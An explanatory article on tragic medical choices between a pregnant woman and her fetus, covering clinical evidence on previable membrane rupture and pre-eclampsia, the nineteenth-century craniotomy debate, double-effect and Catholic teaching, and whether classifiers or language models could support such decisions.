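# Forced choices in medicine, such as saving the mother or the baby, and whether algorithms can make them

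## What is a forced choice in medicine, and how does a learned system make one?

A forced choice is a decision that nobody can put off or avoid, and in which every option brings serious harm. The best-known is the choice between a mother and her baby, when treating a pregnant woman may mean the death of the fetus. Doctors also face forced choices in intensive care, where they decide whether to continue life support, and in hospitals that have more patients than beds or organs. Ethicists, religious authorities and courts have proposed answers. A newer question is whether software that learns from examples could make these choices or help to make them.

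### An invented case

This example uses an invented patient and real published figures. A woman is 21 weeks pregnant and her membranes have ruptured, so the fluid around the fetus is leaking. Her temperature is 37.8 °C and rising, and her pulse is fast. Her doctors suspect a growing infection in the womb. If they end the pregnancy now, they protect her, but the fetus dies. If they wait, the fetus has a small chance of reaching an age at which it could survive birth, but she may develop sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

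Goodfellow, Care and colleagues (2024), in *Preterm prelabour rupture of membranes before 23 weeks' gestation*, collected cases from UK maternity units over 18 months. Among women whose membranes ruptured at 20 or 21 weeks and who waited, 28% (21 of 74) had a baby who survived to leave hospital. Counting every ended pregnancy and every missing outcome as a death lowers the figure to 20%. Across the whole study, which covered ruptures at 16 to 22 weeks, 12% of the women carrying one baby developed sepsis, and two of the 364 women died.

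Kolcu and Ayvacı Taşan (2026), in *Maternal morbidity and neonatal survival after periviable PPROM*, compared women who continued the pregnancy with women who ended it at one hospital in Istanbul. Serious complications occurred in 32.1% of those who continued and 11.7% of those who ended it. The two groups differed from the start, but after the researchers matched similar women, the odds of complications were still about three times as high for those who continued. Each extra day in the womb raised the baby's odds of survival by about 6%, while the mother's risk did not rise with each day.

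None of these figures quite fits the invented woman. The Istanbul study excluded women with a medical reason not to wait, and the British survival figure excludes pregnancies that ended because doctors found severe infection. Her prospects are probably worse than the published ones, but we don't know by how much.

A firm diagnosis of infection would rule out waiting, according to the US guidance in *Management of previable and periviable preterm prelabor rupture of membranes* (Battarbee, Osmundson and colleagues, 2024). Doctors often diagnose infection from a temperature of at least 38 °C plus one other sign, such as a fast pulse or a tender womb, and she falls just short of this. But under the same guidance, the absence of fever is no reason to delay treatment, because symptoms can be faint this early in pregnancy. The guidance cites a French inquiry into seven deaths among women who had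 waited. None had shown signs of infection on admission, and once doctors identified an infection, the median time to death was 18 hours. The team cannot postpone the decision until the diagnosis is clear, because that would mean waiting, which is one of the two options.

### Three kinds of difficulty

The choice is difficult partly because no one knows whether she has an infection. A perfect test might remove the difficulty. If it came back positive, the guidance would specify what to do, and if it came back negative, she could reasonably choose to wait.

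Suppose instead that the test returned exact odds, say (again with invented numbers) a one in five chance that the baby survives and a one in fifty chance that the woman dies. Even with no facts missing, two competent doctors could disagree about whether the duty to protect the woman outweighs the duty to give the fetus its chance. Perhaps one duty does take precedence, but the person who has to act cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* classes this as an epistemic conflict.

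It is also possible that neither duty is stronger. Philosophers call that an ontological conflict, and they dispute whether any exist. At the bedside, it may feel exactly like not knowing the facts or not knowing which duty is stronger. Better tests resolve ignorance of the facts, and better argument might resolve ignorance about which duty is stronger, but neither helps if no duty is stronger.

Only an ontological conflict counts as a *moral dilemma* in the strict sense. Someone in a dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The man faces a conflict between returning the weapon and protecting other people, but it is not a dilemma because the duty to protect clearly overrides the duty to return the weapon.

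A forced choice need not be a dilemma either. An army medic who can save a soldier only by amputating a leg with too little anaesthetic inflicts terrible pain but still does the right thing. Amputation is the *less-worse option*, which is harmful but does less harm or wrong than the others. A *tragic choice* is a forced choice that leaves a serious moral claim unmet whatever anyone does. If a fetus at 21 weeks has a serious claim to life, the invented case is tragic even for a doctor who is certain that ending the pregnancy is less bad. Someone who thinks the fetus has no such claim will think the case is sad but has a right answer.

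### Four principles without a ranking

Doctors most often discuss such cases in terms of the four principles set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Beauchamp and Childress first published in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting patients make informed decisions about their own treatment. Beneficence is the duty to do good and prevent harm, and non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Justice means treating people fairly, including when dividing scarce care.

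In the invented case, respect for autonomy means the woman's decision carries great weight. Beneficence gives the doctors a reason to end the pregnancy before she becomes septic and, if the fetus counts as a patient, a reason to give it time. Non-maleficence counts against causing the fetus's death and against exposing the woman to a lethal infection. Battarbee and colleagues take justice to forbid treating patients differently simply because they are pregnant.

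Each principle binds only *prima facie*, meaning it applies unless a weightier consideration overrides it in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress refuse to rank the four principles in advance. They object in particular to readers who put autonomy first, writing that it has "no more and no less weight than the others in the abstract". When principles conflict, doctors have to specify them (spell out what each one requires in that sort of case) and then balance them.

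Other writers do rank the competing interests or duties. Battarbee and colleagues hold that when the medical interests of woman and fetus cannot be reconciled, hers take priority, though she may choose to accept some risks for the sake of the fetus. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* (Cabar, 2026) adopts a scheme from the bioethicist Diego Gracia in which non-maleficence and justice are public duties that override beneficence and autonomy. Under that scheme, nobody may demand that a woman take extreme risks for a 22-week fetus, but she may freely choose to take them.

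Ranking the four principles cannot settle this case, because non-maleficence applies on both sides and the ranking does not specify whose harm counts for more. The guidance from Battarbee and colleagues is more helpful because it ranks the patients' interests.

### From a written rule to a trained classifier

The fever test is a small formula that people wrote by hand, choosing the 38 °C threshold and the list of signs. Anyone can read the rule and object to it, and changing it takes one edit. But the cutoff is crude, because at 37.8 °C the woman does not meet the test however fast her pulse is. In the Istanbul data, a temperature above 37 °C on admission was the strongest predictor of complications, multiplying the odds by about four.

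A *learned system* gets its behaviour from examples instead. The kind that matters most here is the *classifier*, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital that wanted one for predicting sepsis after ruptured membranes would go about it roughly like this:

1. Developers gather the records of past patients, with the temperature, pulse, blood results and week of pregnancy of each.
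2. They attach a *label* to every record, which is the answer the system should learn to reproduce. Here the label is 1 if the woman developed sepsis and 0 if she did not.
3. The program gives each measurement a weight, at first an arbitrary one. For each patient it multiplies the measurements by their weights and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score *z*. It then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).
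4. It compares the probability with the label and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over all the records until the errors stop shrinking.
5. The developers test the result on patients whose records played no part in the training.

This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. A neural network chains together many similar steps and may have millions of weights, but developers train it on the same principle.

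Suppose the finished model gives the invented woman a score of −1.4, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.20. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 women with that prediction will develop sepsis. To turn the probability into a recommendation, someone has to add a *threshold*, a probability at or above which the hospital acts. With the same woman, records and model, the system recommends ending the pregnancy if the threshold is 10% and waiting if it is 30%.

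*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of the threshold with a real model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. At a threshold of 6%, the model catches 98% of the cancers and wrongly flags 39% of the women with benign tumours. At 31%, it catches 88% and wrongly flags 15%. The higher threshold produces the fewest mistakes in total, but it is the right choice only if a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation, and nobody can determine how the two compare from patient records alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a methods guide, advises choosing thresholds beforehand in discussion with clinicians and patients, and expecting that one threshold will not suit everybody.

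A system can be trained on what doctors decided instead of what happened to patients, and its output is then the probability that doctors would choose an option. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built such a system for the decision to withdraw life support. They showed 25 invented patients to 36 intensive-care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals. For each patient, the doctor chose to continue treatment, to continue for a trial week, or to withdraw it. They fitted a form of logistic regression to these 900 choices to learn weights for twelve criteria, including age, frailty, expected damage to the heart and lungs, and the wishes of the patient or family. Each 15-year increase in age cut the odds of "continue" against "withdraw" to about a sixth.

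A doctor who enters a real patient's details sees the model's forecast of what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. The system applies no threshold and leaves the decision to the doctor. These forecasts of opinion would differ with other doctors, because those still training in intensive care gave frailty more weight than fully qualified specialists did. The 900 labels do not show whether any of the choices was right.

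### How a language model differs

A *language model* is also a learned system, but it is trained on text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. A doctor can describe a case in ordinary language, and the model generates a reply piece by piece.

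This lets it handle a wider range of questions than the sepsis classifier. The description can include facts that wouldn't appear in a table of blood results, such as two earlier miscarriages or a religious conviction, and the same model can also answer a question about ovarian tumours. But nobody has had to define the possible answers in advance, label a set of similar cases, or fix a threshold. The model's trade-off between the woman's risk and the fetus's chances is spread over billions of weights, so a doctor cannot look it up. The reply may also change with the wording of the question, or between one attempt and the next.

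A chatbot's fluent answer can hide a basic error. In a 2023 commentary on ChatGPT's response to a dilemma about a mother and her unborn baby, Meier found that the chatbot repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. Its answer also implied that overriding a woman's wishes when only her own life is at stake is ethically equivalent to doing so when the baby's life is also at stake, even though that difference was the point of the dilemma. The model was an early one, so its mistakes are poor evidence about current systems.

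The value judgement in a hand-written formula is visible in the formula itself. In a classifier, part of the judgement is in the threshold, which people can inspect, and part is in the choice of labels. In a language model, it results from the training as a whole, and people usually discover it by asking the model many questions and studying the answers.

Any of the three could produce a recommendation for the woman at 21 weeks, but whether there is a right answer to learn depends on why the choice is hard. If the facts are uncertain, records of outcomes can help. If one duty really is stronger and experienced people tend to see which, a system may be able to learn this from their past judgements. If neither is stronger, a label of "end" or "wait" records only what somebody picked. Even if the system were always right, the question of who may decide would remain. The candidates include the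 woman, her doctors, the hospital that bought the software, and whoever set the threshold at 10%.

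## When do doctors have to choose between mother and baby?

For most of its history, the choice between mother and baby arose during labour, when a living, full-term fetus could not fit through the woman's pelvis.

### Craniotomy or caesarean

If forceps failed, a doctor in 1800 had two main operations left. In a *craniotomy* he pierced the fetus's skull, emptied it and pulled the body out through the vagina. In a caesarean he cut through the woman's abdomen and womb and lifted the fetus out. If he did neither, the woman and the fetus would usually both die.

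Craniotomy always killed the fetus, but it was far safer for the woman than a caesarean. The US National Library of Medicine's *Cesarean Section*, a short history of the operation, cites an estimate that not one woman survived a caesarean in Paris between 1787 and 1876. Surgeons left the cut in the womb open because they feared that internal stitches would cause infection and believed the muscle would close by itself. Some women bled to death, and more died of infection.

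Nearly all British and American doctors put the woman first. Fortin (2023), in *Medical Perceptions of the Unborn in Early 19th Century America*, traces how uneasy this made them. Thomas Denman, the most prominent British obstetrician of the late eighteenth century, wrote that the doctor was often "the only advocate for the child" when everyone else in the room wanted the labour over. Yet once craniotomy was the only way to save the woman, Denman felt justified in "acting as if the child were already dead". He thought waiting for the fetus to die was absurd, because by then the woman would be in real danger. Some doctors waited anyway, hoping the fetus would die of natural causes so that they would not have to kill it.

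How often doctors had to choose between mother and baby depended heavily on the doctor. According to figures collected in the 1880s, one obstetrician performed a craniotomy in one of every 141 labours and another in one of every 2,898. Differences between their patients can hardly explain a twentyfold gap. Leading American physicians complained that poorly trained colleagues performed craniotomies when using forceps or repositioning the fetus would have been enough. A more skilled doctor could therefore have avoided many of these choices.

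### How the choice disappeared

Ether came into surgery in 1846 and antiseptics in the 1860s. In 1882 the German obstetrician Max Sänger published a caesarean technique in which the surgeon stitched the womb closed. By the end of the 1880s there were enough operations to compare. The figures below cover four years at a Dresden clinic, ending in December 1887. Busey used them in his 1888 address to Washington obstetricians, *The Wrong of Craniotomy upon the Living Fetus*, to argue that craniotomy on a living fetus had to stop.

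| Operation | Women who died | Babies who left the clinic alive |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy | 2.8% | 0% |
| Labour induced early | 2.2% | 66.6% |
| Turning the fetus and pulling it out | 4.8% | 59.0% |
| Caesarean | 8.6% | 87.0% |

Inducing labour early saved more women and more babies than craniotomy did, but doctors had to know in advance that the woman's pelvis was too narrow. Once she was in labour at full term, it was too late. At Dresden's rates, about six more women would die in 100 caesareans than in 100 craniotomies, but 87 babies would be saved. Busey thought these numbers settled the matter, since all lives were of equal value. He also denied that a woman in labour had any right to choose craniotomy, because she was responsible for the child's existence.

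Busey was a campaigner, and the Dresden results favoured his case, but he also reported 131 caesareans by 73 surgeons in 11 countries. Of those women, 36 died (27%), while 118 of the babies survived. In the United States 11 of 20 women died, including the first five. He quoted one general estimate that craniotomy killed about 8.4% of women. At those rates, performing 100 caesareans instead of craniotomies would have saved about 90 babies but killed about 19 more women, compared with six more at Dresden's rates. The comparison is rough because the women who had the two operations were not alike, but a doctor who accepted the added risk to women in Dresden could reasonably have refused the higher risk in Philadelphia.

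British opinion turned against craniotomy over the same century. Gale (2015), in *A shocking spectacle*, attributes the change partly to new medical knowledge and partly to a shift in how doctors valued the woman and the child. The Practitioner's *100 years ago* (2022) reprints a 1922 piece by a doctor who remembered "considerable discussion whether the child or the mother should be sacrificed". He wrote that a caesarean would now almost certainly save both, and he was confident that it was also less dangerous for the woman than craniotomy. He preferred it even when the fetus was already dead.

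He gave no figures, and he was describing places with a competent surgeon at hand. Still, some dilemmas end this way. Surgeons improved one option until it was better for both patients, so nobody had to settle whether the woman's life counted for more than the baby's. But to get there, some women had to undergo the early operations while these were still the more dangerous choice for them.

Better medicine can create a choice between mother and baby as well as remove one. When no baby born at 23 or 24 weeks could survive, a woman who became dangerously ill at that stage had no reason to stay pregnant for the baby's sake. Doctors advised immediate delivery for severe pre-eclampsia (described below) before 24 weeks, because the babies did badly and the women suffered serious complications. *Expectant management of preeclampsia with severe features* re-examines that advice because more of the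 most premature babies now survive.

### Could the fetus survive if nobody treated the woman?

The answer depends largely on how far the pregnancy has gone. A fetus is *viable* once it can survive outside the womb, but no single week marks that point. Battarbee and colleagues, citing a 2013 expert workshop and related guidance, give survival rates of 5 to 6% for babies born before 23 weeks, 23 to 27% at 23 weeks, 42 to 59% at 24 and 67 to 76% at 25. Nearly all the survivors born before 23 weeks had serious health problems. These figures are old, and the best units now do better. WHO's (2018) recommendation on severe pre-eclampsia leaves the threshold to be agreed locally, based on local resources and survival rates. A woman at 24 weeks may therefore face a hard choice in one hospital but not in another where the baby could not survive either way.

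Before viability, the fetus cannot outlive the woman, so if her illness is about to kill her, leaving her untreated does not save the fetus. Many illnesses carry a less immediate risk, and she might survive long enough to have a living baby. The same diagnosis can therefore belong in different groups at different weeks of pregnancy, or even on different days.

### When both would die

An established infection in the womb at 21 weeks of pregnancy is the clearest example. The fetus can't survive outside the womb, and if the pregnancy continues, the infection threatens both the woman's life and the fetus's. Ending the pregnancy shortens the fetus's life only slightly.

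Severe pre-eclampsia can force the same choice. This disorder of pregnancy raises blood pressure and can damage the liver, kidneys and brain. Drugs control the pressure and help prevent fits, but the disease does not resolve until the pregnancy ends. The guidance *Pregnancy in patients with chronic kidney disease undergoing dialysis* recommends ending the pregnancy if severe features appear before 23 weeks. It also recommends this at any stage for complications including eclampsia (fits), fluid on the lungs, a placenta that has come away from the womb, and high blood pressure that three drugs have failed to bring down.

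Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which makes the right side of the heart work harder to pump blood through them. Pregnancy increases the volume of blood by up to a half, and a strained heart may fail. In older studies, between a quarter and more than a third of pregnant women with the condition died, many in the days after the birth. Specialist centres have since reported lower death rates, but cardiologists still advise these women not to become pregnant. In a well-known case at a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, doctors judged that a woman's heart was failing at 11 weeks of pregnancy. If the heart is failing that early, the fetus has no prospect of reaching viability.

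Doctors also face this choice with some cancers. Acute leukaemia can kill within weeks, so a woman who puts off treatment in early pregnancy may well die before the fetus is viable.

In all these cases, doctors must choose between one death and two. For anyone who counts lives, ending the pregnancy is the less bad option. People who object to it usually argue that doctors may not kill the fetus even to prevent a second death. In practice, the prognosis is often the harder matter, because doctors are more confident in some cases than in others that both will die.

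### When treating her also helps the fetus

Doctors do not have to choose between mother and baby when a woman has a cardiac arrest late in pregnancy, because delivering the baby quickly can help both. From about 20 weeks, the womb is heavy enough to press on the large blood vessels when the woman lies on her back, so less blood returns to her heart and chest compressions work less well. Rescuers push the womb to one side to reduce the pressure. If her heart does not restart within about four minutes, they perform an emergency caesarean where she lies, aiming to deliver the baby by about the fifth minute. Delivery relieves the pressure and gives the woman a better chance. It is also a viable baby's only chance, because a fetus runs out of oxygen within minutes when its mother has no circulation. The operation might still save the woman at 21 weeks, when the baby would not survive it.

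Pre-eclampsia near the end of pregnancy is similar. *Gestational Hypertension and Preeclampsia*, the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary of American specialist guidance, recommends delivery from 34 weeks if severe features are present, once the woman is stable. By then the baby will usually do well outside the womb, and the disease harms the mother and threatens the placenta that feeds the baby. Infection after viability is also similar, since delivery takes the baby out of an infected womb, though a very premature baby then faces the risks of being born early.

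### When the two compete

What remains are the cases in which waiting would help the fetus and harm the woman, or might do so.

The most thoroughly studied case is early rupture of the membranes with no sign of infection yet. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, among British women who continued the pregnancy, 18% had a baby who survived to leave hospital if the rupture came at 16 or 17 weeks, 24% if it came at 18 or 19 weeks, and 38% if it came at 22 weeks. Waiting helped mostly by giving the baby more time in the womb. The surviving babies were born at a median of 29 weeks and 4 days, typically many weeks after the rupture. But 39% of the women who waited gave birth within a week.

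Survival figures depend on who is counted. *Long-term outcomes after previable pPROM* (2026) followed 109 infants whose mothers' membranes had ruptured before 23 weeks, and about 70% of them lived to leave hospital. That is far higher than the British result, but the study included only infants who received active care, which left out pregnancies that had already ended in a loss. A woman deciding on the day her waters break needs a figure that includes those losses. In another cohort of 130 pregnancies, cited in *Agent, Dose and Duration* (2026), survival was 12% after a rupture before 20 weeks and 44% after one at 20 to 23 weeks.

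On the woman's side, Battarbee and colleagues describe an American study of three hospitals in which 108 women chose to wait and 100 ended the pregnancy. Complications affected 60% of the first group and 33% of the second. The outcomes for those who waited were:

- 16% had no complication and a baby who survived;
- 23% had a complication and a baby who survived;
- 24% had no complication but lost the baby;
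- 37% had a complication and lost the baby.

The last outcome was the most common. The phrase "mother or baby" leaves it out by implying that a risk to one at least saves the other's life.

Estimates of the risk of death are much less certain. French investigators put it at 45 per 100,000 women with this complication. The two deaths among 364 British women give a rate of about 549 per 100,000, but with so few deaths the true rate could plausibly lie between 151 and 1,981. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that earlier studies of more than 700 women had recorded no deaths. Most of those studies came from a handful of hospitals, often specialist ones, whereas the British team surveyed every maternity unit in the country.

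Ending the pregnancy does not remove the danger either. Sepsis developed in 10% of British women carrying one baby who chose to end the pregnancy at once, and in 13% of those who first waited, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly a quarter of the women in the first group already had a severe infection or sepsis when their doctors advised ending the pregnancy, so the comparison makes termination look riskier than it should. Speed also matters, because among women who waited and became septic, the median time from the rupture of the membranes to the diagnosis of sepsis was two days, the same as the median time it took to carry out an immediate termination.

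In severe pre-eclampsia, the interests of the woman and the fetus conflict most from just below viability until about 34 weeks. In a 2024 review for family doctors, Farahi recommends that women between 24 and 34 weeks stay in hospital and be closely monitored, as long as neither the woman nor the fetus gets worse. According to the AAFP summary, delaying delivery is not appropriate if the infant is not expected to survive, because nothing then offsets the woman's extra risk. WHO estimates that waiting gains one to two weeks on average, so a fetus a week or two short of the local viability threshold might still benefit.

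*Outcomes following medical termination versus prolonged pregnancy in women with severe preeclampsia* (2021) compared two centres with opposite policies for women who developed the condition before 26 weeks. One ended the pregnancies and the other prolonged them, by 11 days on average. Rates of short-term complications in the women were similar and none of them died, but the study was too small to rule out a rare death. At the centre that prolonged pregnancies, about 27% of the babies survived, many with serious complications. One in five of the women there had a caesarean with a vertical cut high in the womb, which carries a 4 to 9% risk that the womb will tear in a later pregnancy.

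Cancer is different, because the fetus could often survive if the woman went untreated. Removing the womb or irradiating the pelvis for cervical cancer ends a pregnancy that is not yet viable. Chemotherapy in the first three months can cause miscarriage or malformations, but doctors can give many of the drugs once the organs have formed, which largely removes the conflict. Otherwise, the woman can sometimes postpone treatment until the baby can be born. A delay of a few weeks seems to add little risk for some early cancers but may make fast-growing ones incurable.

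A woman with pulmonary hypertension whose heart is still working well enough for now also belongs in this group. If she continues the pregnancy, the fetus may reach viability, or she may die before then. Doctors can tell her what happened to other women, but most published case series are small.

### What obstetricians and midwives say

The *CROss-Country Ultrasound Study* was mainly about ultrasound, but it also asked clinicians in several countries about situations in which the woman's health and the fetus's health conflict. The researchers used a common list of topics, let people talk freely, and sorted the transcripts into themes.

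| Country | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 obstetricians at two large hospitals | Individual interviews, 2012 |
| Vietnam | 17 doctors at six hospitals in the north | Individual interviews, nearly all through an interpreter, 2013 |
| Sweden | 11 obstetricians at five clinics | Individual interviews, 2013 |
| Rwanda | 23 midwives | Six focus groups, 2015 |

The Swedish obstetricians all agreed that if a woman's condition required treatment or early delivery, her wellbeing came first, even at the expense of the fetus. But *Two sides of the same coin* (Åhman, Persson and colleagues, 2015) reports that they sometimes agreed to postpone a delivery for the sake of the fetus when this was not the best course for the woman, usually at her request. Most women urged them to do "everything possible" for the child, and one doctor spoke of having to call a halt before a woman pushed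 herself "over the precipice". Some obstetricians also suspected that the risks to the woman were played down when doctors explained a treatment for the fetus. If they were right, some women who appear to choose these sacrifices freely do so without full information.

Most of the Rwandan midwives had seen a decision to save either the woman or the fetus. In severe illness, the woman usually took priority, according to Holmlund, Ntaganira and colleagues (2017), in *Improved maternity care if midwives learn to perform ultrasound*. One midwife described a different rule, in which physicians went by each patient's chance of survival. The two rules will often lead to the same choice, because a woman generally has better odds than a very premature baby, but they would lead to different choices for a dying woman with a healthy fetus at 30 weeks. The midwives also said they respected a woman's refusal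 to end a pregnancy. A physician led these discussions, which may have made some midwives more guarded, although they admitted to using the ultrasound machine in secret.

In *‘Women think pregnancy management means obstetric ultrasound’* (Edvardsson, Graner and colleagues, 2015), most of the doctors in Vietnam said they always put the woman first, but several then described exceptions. The fetus was given more priority if the couple had been infertile or had used assisted fertilisation. One doctor explained that a woman who already had children would normally get priority, whereas after infertility the family would try its best to put the fetus first. The medical prospects of the woman and fetus are the same in both cases, but after infertility the pregnancy seems less replaceable to the family. The husband and his family had an important say, and the cost of care also influenced the decision.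 Sometimes relatives pressed for a termination to save the woman, and sometimes they wanted to protect the fetus without grasping how ill she was. The researchers connect this to the pressure on married women in Vietnam to have children, particularly sons.

The Australian obstetricians were the least certain that the woman still ranked above the fetus. In *Ultrasound's 'window on the womb' brings ethical challenges* (Edvardsson, Small and colleagues, 2015), several said that the weight given to the fetus had grown during their careers. They attributed this to better care for premature babies, new treatments before birth, and ultrasound images, which made parents and sometimes doctors feel attached to the fetus. One recalled colleagues in fetal medicine who had come to see the woman's skin as merely a "barrier" between them and their patient. But another, describing severe pre-eclampsia at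 24 weeks with a poorly grown, barely viable fetus, gave the traditional advice to end the pregnancy for the woman's sake. All agreed that they could never act for the fetus without the woman's consent.

The 65 clinicians, whom the researchers chose for variety or because they were on duty, were describing their own conduct, and nobody checked their accounts against hospital records or asked the women. Even so, clinicians in all four countries said they seldom met women who refused a treatment that would help the fetus. They said they much more often met women who were willing to take risks for it, a situation that the usual picture of the dilemma leaves out. In Sweden and Australia, some doctors thought it was their job to stop these women.

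## Whose life comes first, according to ethics, religion and law?

The clinicians in those interviews mostly described what they do, while philosophers, religious authorities and lawmakers have tried to work out what would justify it. One of the oldest answers still used in hospitals is based on what the doctor intends rather than on a comparison of the woman's life with the baby's.

### Double effect

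The doctrine of *double effect* holds that it may be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, even where causing the same harm intentionally would not be. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used this reasoning to argue that a person may kill an attacker if the aim is only to stay alive. Glackin and Mills, in *Termination of Pregnancy, Article 40.3.3, and the Law of Intended Consequences*, quote the standard Catholic version, which has four conditions. The table applies these conditions to two operations that both end in the death of the fetus.

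| Condition | Removing a cancerous womb | Craniotomy |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Met: the surgeon removes a diseased organ | Disputed: the doctor crushes a living fetus's skull |
| The doctor does not will the harm and would avoid it if possible | Met | Disputed: nobody wants the death, but the doctor chooses the crushing |
| The good does not come about through the harm | Met: the surgery would help her just as much if she were not pregnant | Not met, on the traditional reading: crushing the skull is what frees her |
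| The good is important enough to justify allowing the harm | Met: her life is at stake | Met |

So a surgeon may remove the womb, but a doctor facing an obstructed labour must let the woman die, even if the fetus will die with her. This distinction seems trivial to many people, since the fetus dies either way.

The doctrine is more convincing outside obstetrics. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five men unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think he should steer. Now suppose a judge can stop a riot that will kill five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled, though the numbers are the same. Double effect explains the difference, because the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death, whereas the driver's plan would still work if the man on the track escaped.

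The difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the aim. A doctor performing a craniotomy could say that he wants only a smaller head, and that the death is a side effect. The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought this argument would make nonsense of the doctrine. She imagined cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They dynamite him, then explain that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Some effects are too close to the aim to count as side effects, but nobody has produced an agreed test of how close they must be.

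Glackin and Mills develop their argument using ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube. The embryo cannot survive there, and if the tube bursts the woman may bleed to death. Doctors can remove the tube with the embryo inside, open the tube and take out only the embryo, or give a drug that stops the embryo growing. Strict Catholic readings allow only the removal of the tube, because the surgeon then operates on a damaged organ and not on the embryo. This option also does the most damage to the woman, because it reduces her chance of a later pregnancy. Glackin and Mills argue that the intention is the same in all three treatments, because doctors would judge any of them a failure if the embryo somehow survived and implanted elsewhere in the woman's body.

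A defender can reply that the doctors would be disappointed only because the pregnancy still endangered her, not because the embryo was alive. That seems right, but this defense applies to the other two treatments as much as to removing the tube.

### Foot on harming and failing to help

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, wrote that she had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive. She came to think that the important distinction was instead between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, with the negative ones generally stricter. In her examples, a tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but a judge would have to injure one man in order to help five others.

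Foot tested the two theories with a case in which they give different answers. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a patient nobody can move. His death would help no one, so it is a side effect. Running the process still seems wrong, and her theory explains that this is because the hospital would be injuring him to aid others.

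She then turned to pregnancy and separated situations that the phrase "mother or baby" runs together.

- **Both will die unless the doctor kills the fetus.** Foot saw no serious conflict of interests here, because the fetus loses nothing it could have kept. The doctor may operate, by whatever method. She counted it "a great objection" to the ban on intended killing that it applies even in this case.
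- **An operation can save either one at the cost of the other.** It is better to save one than none. Foot thought we would probably favour the woman, but that a few years later we might easily favour the child.
- **The woman will die if nobody acts, but the fetus can then be delivered safely.** Foot called this the worst dilemma. If the fetus has the rights of a born child, the ban on operating may be correct, though not for the reason double effect gives. We would not kill a toddler whose presence was somehow fatal to his mother. Foot left open whether a fetus has such rights.

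Most obstructed labours in 1800 fell into the first category, so her argument supports Denman's practice without requiring anyone to decide what a fetus is worth.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between harming and failing to help matters. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. One drowns his cousin in the bath, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. The two men seem equally wicked. Foot's essay already answers most of this objection. She agreed that letting someone die can be as bad as murder, as when a parent starves a child, and claimed only that the distinction matters in some cases.

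Foot's treatment of the doomed fetus is easier to challenge. If doctors may kill someone who is about to die anyway in order to save another person, it is not obvious why they may not kill a dying patient whose heart could save a stranger. Foot mentioned in passing that it may matter whether the victim's own presence is the threat, as it is with the stuck explorer and the fetus in an obstructed labour, but not with the dying patient. Her argument depends heavily on this distinction, but she did not develop it.

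### Catholic teaching and the dispute over craniotomy

The Catholic Church forbids direct abortion without exception. Pope John Paul II defined it in 1995 as abortion "willed as an end or as a means". What makes an abortion direct is much less settled, as the history in *Magisterial teaching on vital conflicts* shows. In the fifteenth century, Antoninus of Florence allowed a physician to end a pregnancy to save the woman before the fetus received a rational soul, which theologians thought happened at about forty days for males and later for females. A century later, Antoninus of Corduba distinguished treatments that themselves restore health, but may also cause a miscarriage, from treatments that are themselves deadly. The French Jesuit Théophile Raynaud went furthest, arguing that even a fetus with a soul could be an unjust attacker, whom one could kill to defend the woman.

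In 1884 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, told the Archbishop of Lyons that Catholic schools could not safely teach that craniotomy is permissible when woman and fetus will otherwise both die. In 1895 it also rejected inducing labour before viability, and in 1902 the removal of an immature ectopic fetus. Sänger had published his method of stitching the womb after a caesarean two years before the first ruling, and as the operation became safer over the following decades, fewer women died because craniotomy was forbidden.

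The argument continued, and by the 1930s theologians had come to accept removing a fallopian tube with the embryo inside, which the 1902 wording appears to forbid. In 1970 the American philosopher Germain Grisez argued that even a craniotomy need not be an intended killing, and he later developed the case with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle. They argued that the doctor's purpose is to make the head smaller so that the body can pass through the birth canal. Grisez and Finnis defended the Church's absolute prohibitions, and in 1992 the Archbishop of Washington authorised the publication of a book in which Grisez took this view of craniotomy.

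In *The Relevance Thesis and the Trap of Mistakenly Strict Principles about Abortion*, Masek offers a test to support the view that a doctor who performs a craniotomy to save a woman does not intend the baby's death. The test is whether the doctor would still achieve the goal if everything happened as planned except the death. If the baby somehow survived the craniotomy, the woman would still be safe, so the death was not part of the plan. The test gives a different result for a woman who takes a drug that ends a pregnancy by killing the fetus, because the fetus's survival would defeat her purpose.

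McCarthy (2014), in *Pre-viability inductions in vital conflict cases*, accepts that the fetus's death may be unintended but thinks this makes no difference. The doctor still intends to invade an innocent person's body in a way that is in fact lethal, which McCarthy considers unjust whatever the motive. He compares it to taking a vital organ from a dying patient. Masek objects that a ban on harming one person's body for another's benefit would also rule out living organ donation and many operations on fetuses. This objection does not defeat McCarthy's argument, because the person harmed in those examples can consent and a fetus cannot.

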